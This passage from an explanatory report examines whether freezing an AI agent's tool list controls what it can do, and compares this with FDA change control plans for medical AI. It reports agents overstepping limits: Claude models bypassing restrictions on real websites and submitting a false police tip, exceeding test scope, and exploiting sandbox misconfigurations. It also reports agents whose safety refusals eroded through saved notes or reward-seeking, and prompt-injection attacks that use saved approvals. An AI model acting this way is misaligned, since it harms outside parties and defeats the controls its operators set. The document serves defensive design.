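Cancelling permissions can also prevent agents from finishing tasks. In a test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with cancellation and all 42 without it. Sometimes the contract ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't send another request.

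Commercial coding agents have a similar problem with saved approvals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined eight of them in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) and found that several save a user's approval as a rule for later tasks. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can save the opening words of an approved command, and Goose can save the name of a tool. An approval given for a harmless purpose may then allow a harmful call weeks later, in a different project.

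The researchers ran the same attacks on agents with no saved approvals and on agents that had collected some during harmless tasks. In 508 cases from AgentDojo, saved approvals raised attack success by up to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model. In 55 cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves, the average increase was 24.9 points. The researchers chose harmless tasks that would produce the approvals each attack needed, so ordinary users would probably be less exposed. The attacks worked without any change to a tool or its definition, and freezing the tools would have left every saved approval in place.

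A good lock should therefore allow permissions to be removed at any time, which the Linux switch does not. Removing a tool can interrupt work, but it cannot give the agent a new ability, so it doesn't need the review that adding one does. If the head of IT lets the office assistant attach files for a single mailing, that permission should end once the mailing is sent, and a later mailing should require a new request. The results on real projects suggest that this request should be easy to make, because otherwise people will respond to the failures by granting permissions that never expire.

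## Agents with a shell, and agents that write their own tools

Withholding a tool works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. An agent with a command shell usually has one, because freezing the shell's definition doesn't limit which commands the agent can run. This is the most serious objection to a frozen tool list. Disabling module loading in Linux leaves similar gaps, but the kernel still restricts what ordinary programs may do, while a tool list doesn't restrict what the agent types into a shell.

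A tool's input format is a better guide than its name to how much the tool can do, because any tool that accepts a program as input is general-purpose. A tool that takes a customer number and returns an address can do only that, but a tool called "query_database" that accepts any text in the database's query language can do whatever its account permits, which may include deleting records.

### How a script becomes a tool

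Suppose a version of the office assistant has only one tool, a shell, which the head of IT approved for converting files. An employee asks which customers are more than 30 days late in paying. The invoices are 400 PDF files in a shared folder. The assistant extracts the text of one and finds the due date, then notices that the date is written differently on other invoices. Reading them one at a time would take hundreds of commands, so it writes a short program that reads every invoice and prints the names of the late payers. It saves the program as `late_payers.py` and runs it.

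On Thursday another employee asks the same question. The assistant finds the file in the folder and gets the answer with one command. A week later somebody wants to remind the customers who are late paying, so the assistant writes a second script that runs the first and emails each of them through the company's mail server. The office can now chase late payments automatically without the head of IT knowing, while the host still lists one tool and the hash of its definition still matches.

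Saved scripts can increase what the assistant manages to do in practice, even if it could have typed the same commands on the first day. A job that needs hundreds of correct commands will often fail, but a script can reduce it to a single command, which rarely fails. The head of IT has to plan for this increase.

### What self-made tools are worth

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent that fixes software bugs gains from writing its own tools. They started from mini-SWE-agent, an existing agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is a shell, and changed only the text that the model reads. The new opening instructions cover how to write a script and use it as a tool. After each command, the model receives a short prompt to review its steps and decide whether another tool would help.

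Some of the resulting scripts replace ordinary commands that are easy to misuse. The standard command for replacing text in a file reports success even if the text wasn't there, so an agent may believe it has made a correction when the file is unchanged. The agent's editing script prints a warning in that case. Other scripts suit a single problem, such as a program the agent wrote for a library catalogue project to display records in a specialised format.

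The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human developers had checked. The table shows the share each model solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and self-made tools | Cost, shell only | Cost with self-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
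| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The gains are 16 to 24 more problems out of 500. Any one could be partly luck, but all four go in the same direction. The models are about a year old, so the table doesn't show how much current ones would gain.

The scripts may not explain all of the improvement. On a random sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 31 without tool-making, 32 with only the new opening instructions, and 38 with both the instructions and the repeated reminders. It wrote about three scripts per problem in each of the last two versions. The reminders may therefore have helped partly by making the model review its work, but the researchers didn't test reminders without tool-making. The gain in this sample is also about three times the same model's gain on all 500 problems.

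Weak models can do worse when they make their own tools. GPT-5-Nano solved 7 problems in the sample, down from 22, because it didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The small sample supports this, but on the full set Gemini 3 Pro gained no more than GPT-5-Mini.

They also compared Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, which has hand-made tools for viewing and editing files and nearly 7,000 lines of code. On the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, SWE-agent solved 43.6% and Live-SWE-agent 45.8%, both with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The difference is 16 problems and could be chance. Even if the two agents perform equally well, an administrator who approves a shell but refuses specialised tools for searching and editing hasn't withheld much, because the agent can write its own.

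An operator who wants these gains with a fixed agent could let the agent improve itself beforehand, then review and freeze the result. Three earlier systems work roughly like this. They change the agent over many practice problems, then use one version for every new problem. The best of them solved 34 of 60 test problems after 512 hours of preparation, while Live-SWE-agent solved 39 with none. Five problems is a small difference, but 512 hours is a lot of preparation. Xia and colleagues also argue that some tools can't be written in advance, because the agent only discovers it needs them while working on the problem.

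### The risks of keeping them

Live-SWE-agent discards its scripts after each problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what can happen when agents keep their scripts. They built 25 cases, each around a different type of security flaw and each with two tasks. The first task is harmless and gives the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second is similar but may contain a trap, such as an archive from a stranger built to make a careless tool write outside the chosen folder and replace a system file. The agent can reuse its saved tool, and a language model then judges whether the agent handled the second task safely.

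Eight models went through all 25 cases, and 131 of the 200 results (65.5%) were unsafe. The unsafe rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool had a flaw in 69 of the unsafe results. In the other 62, the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check, so even a perfect review of every new tool would have missed nearly half of the unsafe results.

A tool that is safe for one kind of data can be unsafe for another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records. Nobody reviewed the program again when the data changed, and it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

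The researchers designed every case around a flaw, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it came out safest. The main results also lack a comparison with agents that write new code for the second task. Those agents might make many of the same mistakes, in which case the problem would be careless programming more than the reuse of tools.

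The agents in this experiment stored their tools in MCP form, as new entries in the toolset. A host with a frozen tool list would have rejected them. But an agent that also has a shell can save the same code in an ordinary file and run it, so freezing the list would not stop it from using a flawed tool.

An agent with a shell and a network connection can also download other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 27, and two models refused only one each. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69%. It still accepted more than a hundred malicious samples, and these figures don't show how many harmless projects it would have refused.

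The researchers propose scanning each new tool for flaws before the agent may keep it, and having a second model check the tool whenever the agent reuses it. The second check is meant to catch tools that are sound but used in the wrong setting. The researchers haven't tested either check.

Saved notes can change an agent's behavior as much as saved programs can, even when its tools and model stay the same. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests before it had any notes. After it worked through three rounds of ordinary coding problems and saved notes on useful strategies, it refused 54.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, its safety on the test questions had fallen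 sharply because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

### Permitted web access on real sites

With a web browser, an agent can open any page and submit any form on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its Claude models did with this access on real websites, some of which belong to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic groups the cases into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form that Claude shouldn't have, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

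Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that in most cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and on this page it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them in October.

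A freeze would not have blocked any of the four kinds, because none requires an addition to the tool list. Browsing and fetching pages were already permitted. The first kind goes further than the debt collector in the office, because an agent that can run commands on an outside server has in effect gained a second shell. That shell isn't on any list in the host, and the limits on the first shell don't apply to it.

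Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That removes the capability instead of freezing it, which is a serious drawback because some of these evaluations had internet access on purpose, so that Anthropic could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

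The report doesn't give the number of cases or of runs searched, so it can't show how often this happens. A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a rate, but for much harsher conditions. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An office assistant that looks up train times is in a very different position, but the result shows that an agent given network access for one purpose can use it for others. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

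### Running the shell in isolation

The usual reply to the objection is to accept that the agent can run any program and to limit what the program can reach. A sandbox, such as a virtual machine, contains only the files and software for the task. The agent can write any script there, but the script can't open the payroll database if the sandbox has no connection to it.

Isolation works well for an agent that repairs software, because the agent can work on a copy of the code and hand back its changes for a person to review. An office assistant is harder to isolate because it has to read real calendars and write to real customers. Each service it needs requires a connection outside the isolated environment, and the assistant can misuse any connection it has.

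Sandboxes seem to hold when people set them up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through the records of recent internal evaluations. Among evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several mistakes people had made in configuring sandboxes, which models had exploited without compromising any outside system.

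Four earlier tests ended worse, with Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the environment to the open internet. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in a set that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

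The operator should therefore try to reach forbidden systems from inside the sandbox before approving it, and again after every configuration change. Otherwise a freeze may preserve a configuration mistake. Anthropic has also deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a useful second barrier, but unlike a missing connection, it stops only the attempts it recognises.

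### Limiting the network and the credentials

An operator can keep the shell and restrict its network connection instead. Blocking all outside addresses stops the agent from downloading unreviewed code, sending files to strangers and submitting forms on public websites. It also stops the agent from installing a missing software library or reading current documentation. This may not hinder programming much once the necessary software is installed, since the example scripts that Xia and colleagues describe all work on local files, but it would make an assistant that does research on the web useless.

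The compromise is a list of permitted addresses. It has the same weakness as a list of permitted tools, because permission for a website normally covers everything on that site, including its forms. In the Philadelphia case, the operator couldn't have written a useful list because the task was to visit randomly selected pages. A rule against submitting forms would have worked better there, but an agent that books train tickets has to submit forms.

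Credentials, the passwords and access keys that the agent's programs use, offer more precise control. If the assistant's account can't read the payroll database, no script it writes can query payroll through that account. An account that may read invoices but not send email would have allowed `late_payers.py` and stopped the reminders. Someone has to create a separate account for the agent and decide what access each job requires. It is tempting to avoid that work by reusing an employee's account that already has access to everything.

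### Discarding saved files after each task

If the operator deletes the sandbox after each task and starts the next one from a clean copy, scripts and notes can't accumulate. A flawed unpacking tool is gone before the second archive arrives, and a lesson about refunds can't carry over to later customers. The office's debt collector would not have developed in two stages, although an employee could still have asked for all of it at once.

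The benchmark results suggest that this reduces performance little. Live-SWE-agent already discards its tools after each problem, so all of its measured gains come from scripts that the agent wrote and used within one problem. The agent does have to write similar search and editing scripts repeatedly, and Xia and colleagues would like future versions to save the useful ones. An operator could allow this by having a person review each saved script as a new tool before adding it to the clean copy. The reviewer should also record which job the script is for, because a sound tool can be unsafe for a different job.

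Deletion removes only what is in the sandbox. A coding agent is supposed to make lasting changes to a company's code, and those changes may include scripts that the agent finds and runs in its next task. An assistant with email can likewise send itself a note. The operator therefore also has to review what leaves the sandbox. Many companies already do this for code, but few do it for email.

### Replacing the shell with narrow tools

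The most thorough solution is to remove the shell. The head of IT wanted the assistant to convert files to PDF, and a tool that did only that would not have let it query payroll or chase debts. If the list contains only narrow tools, freezing it once again limits what the assistant can do, unless the code behind the tools changes.

The same approach works for web access. Willison (2025) singles out the strictest setting of Anthropic's web-fetching tool, which stops the model from opening addresses it has made up. This blocks the common attack in which hidden instructions make a model put private data into a web address and then open it. However, the tool accepts any address in the user's message, and many applications paste outside text into that message.

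Narrow tools fail when the work is unpredictable. Nobody would have thought to approve a viewer for library catalogue records before the agent needed one. Xia and colleagues never removed the shell in their tests, so the tests don't show how much a programming agent would lose without one. Sometimes an agent loses nothing. In the earlier PRISM experiments, one agent found the cause of a failed software release just as well without its terminal.

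When a restricted web tool can't open a page, a user who doesn't know this may mistake the AI's answer for a summary of the page. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests in which Claude usually hadn't read the page it was asked about. Claude Code refused Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge before sending any request, because Anthropic keeps a blocklist whose criteria it doesn't publish. Other sites blocked Claude or automated visitors in general, and a more permissive tool wouldn't necessarily get past those blocks.

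The restriction also has to cover the whole set of tools. If the assistant has a restricted web-fetching tool and a shell with an open network connection, the fetching tool's limits don't apply to requests from the shell.

### What to freeze besides the list

If the agent keeps its shell, the operator has to lock the environment it runs in, because that environment determines what the shell's programs can do. The entries below are for the office assistant.

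| What to freeze | What could otherwise change under the same tool list | What the freeze holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The account's permissions and access keys | Someone widens the account's access, and scripts can read payroll | Jobs that need new data |
| Permitted network addresses | The assistant downloads new programs or sends files to a new site | Research on unlisted sites |
| Installed software | A new library lets the assistant control other machines | Security fixes for that software |
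| Scripts and notes kept between tasks | Last week's script or a misleading note affects today's work | Learning from earlier tasks |
| Instructions and the host program | New wording leads the assistant to write its own tools | Small corrections |
| The model | A stronger model makes better use of the same shell | Improvements, including safer behaviour |

Mini-SWE-agent and Live-SWE-agent differ only in the text that the model reads, yet people may overlook the instructions because they look harmless. The host's procedure for combining answers matters too. Shao and colleagues used software to optimise how an agent worked on programming tasks, which produced a workflow that made three attempts and combined them into one answer. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured more detailed answers, even though the workflow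 had seemed harmless.

The model has to be able to write files during a task, so no freeze can cover everything. A head of IT who approves a shell is therefore approving any program that this account can run on this machine, with these files and network connections. If the office can't accept that, freezing the tool list won't make it acceptable, and the assistant should get a PDF converter instead of a shell.

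## Medical AI: locked at authorisation, changed under a plan approved in advance

Few offices freeze the model behind an assistant, but medical regulators have long assumed that an AI product stays as they reviewed it. In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reviews it before it may be sold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

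### What "locked" means

Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that the algorithm can't change over time. A locked program that reads X-rays doesn't learn from the X-rays it reads. The opposite is continuous learning, in which software retrains the model on new data and puts the retrained model into use automatically.

The manufacturer of a locked device can still write a new version and send it to hospitals. Unlike a Linux kernel with module loading disabled, the device need not contain a mechanism to block the new version, but the law may require the manufacturer to get the FDA's permission first.

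Whether a change requires a new submission depends on the change and on how the device reached the market. Most AI devices went through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk products, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Such a device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if there is a major change to its intended use. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, and almost any change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original application.

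The manufacturer makes the first judgement about which changes qualify and records the rest in its own files, so it can release a spelling correction in a menu the same day. ChatGPT's snapshot is stricter here because it holds back even a spelling correction in a tool's description.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European law, explains that a locked model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Manufacturers could correct this by updating the model, but the paperwork and expense of a new assessment often deter them.

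### The three parts of a change plan

The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and get them authorised together with the device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gave detailed advice, and the current version (2025) asks for the same three parts. It also keeps a flowchart and example scenarios, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

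In one of the 2024 scenarios, software reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes and flags an image if a tube seems misplaced, so that a radiologist can look at it sooner. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on new X-rays so that it finds more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA gives no accuracy figures, so suppose the software finds 85% of misplaced tubes and the manufacturer is aiming for 90%.

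The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists these two changes and the reason for each. It also states how often updates will come, whether a person or the software will put them into use, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. One could be "increase sensitivity from 85% to 90% by retraining on new X-rays", but "improve the software" would be too vague.

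The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance. The test X-rays must not have been used in training and should generally come from several other hospitals. The protocol links each planned change to its own test. It also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the new version and, where relevant, when it will go back to the old one.

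The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests address them. For example, a model that finds more misplaced tubes might also flag more correctly placed ones, and urgent images would wait behind false alarms. The assessment would describe this risk and identify the test that measures false alarms.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it can't resolve its objections to the plan, it may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later retrain the model, run the agreed tests and, if the model passes, release it without a new submission. The manufacturer then updates the labelling and keeps records of what it did. Changing the plan generally does require a new submission, so a manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark after a failed test.

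In the FDA's scenario, the manufacturer then uses the same X-rays to train the model to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one but still needs a new submission. The plan didn't cover pneumothorax, so nobody has reviewed which errors would matter or what a radiologist would do with the result. The law also requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use.

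The guidance draws the same line for other invented devices.

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Retraining to the agreed sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Detecting pneumothorax |
| Photographs of skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
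| Intensive-care monitoring | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict a patient's decline before it begins |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients by the agreed method | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator manufacturer made a change that was in its plan, but the change fell outside the plan simply because the manufacturer could not follow the agreed test. The monitoring software example is closer to replacing an agent's model. Its manufacturer retrained it to improve its alarms and found that it could now also predict a patient's decline, which nobody had intended. Although the retraining followed the plan, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability.

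If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have such products seized or ask a court to stop their sale.

### A lung-scan program updated under its plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for changing it later. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

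Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If this information is missing, version 2 uses version 1 instead. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clearing more than 80% of those without it (specificity). Version 2 also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below version 1 on either measure.

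The researchers ran both versions on the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 and version 1 identified 34. Of the other 217 patients, version 2 cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed easily, although the test doesn't show that it is better. A version slightly worse than version 1 could also have passed, because the plan rules out large losses but doesn't require a gain.

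The comparison is also a rare measurement of the harm a lock would have done. If IMVARIA had kept version 1, the system would have missed three more of these 83 patients, a difference that could be due to chance. But a lock does the most harm when patients or scanners have changed since authorisation, and the comparison can't show that because it used a fixed set of scans from 2005 to 2018.

If each update's accuracy only had to be within 10 points of the previous version's, accuracy could fall a long way over several updates that all passed. Fibresolve's update was instead compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, as in the guidance's monitoring example, which limits the total fall. Reviewers of tool definitions could take the same precaution, because an administrator who compares each new description only with the last one may approve ten small edits that together allow something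 nobody would have approved as a single change.

### How many devices have a plan

Such plans are still uncommon. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this low use a possible missed opportunity and that the barriers to using plans remain unidentified.

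Other counts are hard to reconcile with the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found in three years. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or 16.7%, the highest share in any of the counts. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 among radiology devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, which brings the total to 50. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. The radiology review found that the agency's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

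Manufacturers mostly use plans for modest changes. In the radiology review, these were mainly retraining on new data, supporting more equipment and optimising the algorithm. Manufacturers must describe each change beforehand, which fits this pattern and may also explain why plans are rare. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that when makers of innovative devices apply, they often can't anticipate what they will want to change.

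Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements, the three parts and a way of notifying users, and found all four in the public information for 72% of the plans. Of the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a notice in the program itself. A radiologist who doesn't reread the manual might not notice that the software has changed.

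The radiology review also found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how large a drop in accuracy would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such rules, because manufacturers can leave confidential details out of the summaries. If the full plans don't contain them, they permit updates to a failing model without ensuring that anyone notices the failure.

### What is known about the harm

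No study seems to have compared locked devices with regularly updated ones. Such a comparison is difficult partly because gradual loss of accuracy leaves few records. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, explains that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it, because a slow decline isn't a reportable event. If a program used to find 85% of misplaced tubes and now finds 80%, the hospital has no single incident to report.

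Recalls give some indirect evidence. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Patients and equipment usually change little in that time, so many of these faults were probably there from the start. A lock keeps such faults in place, and fixing them may require a submission if the fix could significantly affect safety.

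These figures can't show whether looser rules would do better, because they leave out the harmful updates that the FDA's requirements prevented. The FDA recently refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption for programs that help find abnormalities in medical images. According to the radiology review, this refusal suggests that the agency still prefers to manage updates through change plans.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

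The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), it needs a new assessment whenever it undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this, roughly, as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

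Planned changes are therefore exempt from a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must define them during the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation. If the feeding-tube software were sold in Europe, its manufacturer could describe the retraining in that documentation and later carry it out without a new assessment under the Act. Adding pneumothorax detection would require a new assessment because it would give the system a new purpose.

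The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe the planned changes. A provider could try to describe them so broadly that almost anything fits. The FDA has a better-developed safeguard against this because it requires a test linked to each change.

Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, whose concept of a significant change differs from the AI Act's "substantial modification", so an update that the Act exempts might still need approval under the device rules. A proposed reform would add change plans to the device rules too. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for such plans in 2023, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has now finalised its own.

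### Approving changes to an agent's tools by class

The head of IT could write a change plan for the office assistant that allows the calendar supplier to correct the description of "read_calendar" as long as the tool's name and input fields stay the same. Before accepting a new description, the host would run fifty saved requests in a test account and check that the assistant still made the right calls. The impact assessment would include the risk that a new description might contain a hidden instruction that none of the fifty requests triggers, so the host would hold back any text that mentions an email address or another tool. The supplier could then correct a wrong time zone and have the change take effect the same day, while "delete_event" would still need re-approval.

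This would spare the administrator from reviewing many of the harmless changes that make up most of the work. ChatGPT's option to enable only new read actions also lets the customer approve a class of changes in advance, but the class is very broad, and the customer can't set a test for it.

A class of tools needs a limit that is as easy to check as those in the plan for skin-lesion software. That plan set minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum accuracy for the result, so the manufacturer didn't have to list every future smartphone, and anyone can check whether a new one meets them. The office can itself enforce a limit such as "tools that use an account with access only to free and busy times", but with "tools that only read" it has to rely on the supplier's label.

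Tests for a class also need a person or a model to judge the results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses manufacturers that let a language model judge which version of a medical AI is best. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no accuracy standard for such judges, and the article proposes a separate clinical evaluation of any update the judge selects. An office that lets a model decide whether a changed tool still fits an approved class would have the same problem, because a description written to mislead the assistant might also mislead the judge.

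The medical precedent supports approving corrections and compatible updates by class, but gives little support for approving new tools that way. Most of the medical plans cover improvements in how well a device does its existing job. A new tool usually gives the agent another job, so it is more like the pneumothorax detector than the retrained feeding-tube model. The FDA wouldn't allow the detector to be added under the existing plan, even with accuracy figures.

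Tools are also harder to test. A manufacturer can run its software on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed and count the errors. There is no comparable score for how likely an email tool is to send a calendar to a stranger, and the result would depend on what attackers try. The medical tests are meant to catch honest mistakes by a company that the FDA can identify and punish. A supplier who wants to deceive the office can behave well during all fifty requests, as the Deadbugz server did for the first three.

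The medical rules, however, cover two kinds of change that a frozen tool list does not prevent. They apply to changes in the model itself, and they treat a new intended use as a change even if the code stays the same. The head of IT who approved a shell for making PDFs could similarly record that purpose along with the tool. No software would enforce the record, but an employee who wanted the assistant to query payroll would at least know that this use needed a new decision.

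The FDA has not settled how this should work for agents. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that the agency didn't appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, with questions about agents and about foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Katten notes that the paper suggests monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A manufacturer that rents its model from another company could follow its change plan exactly and still find that its device behaves differently because the other company changed the model.
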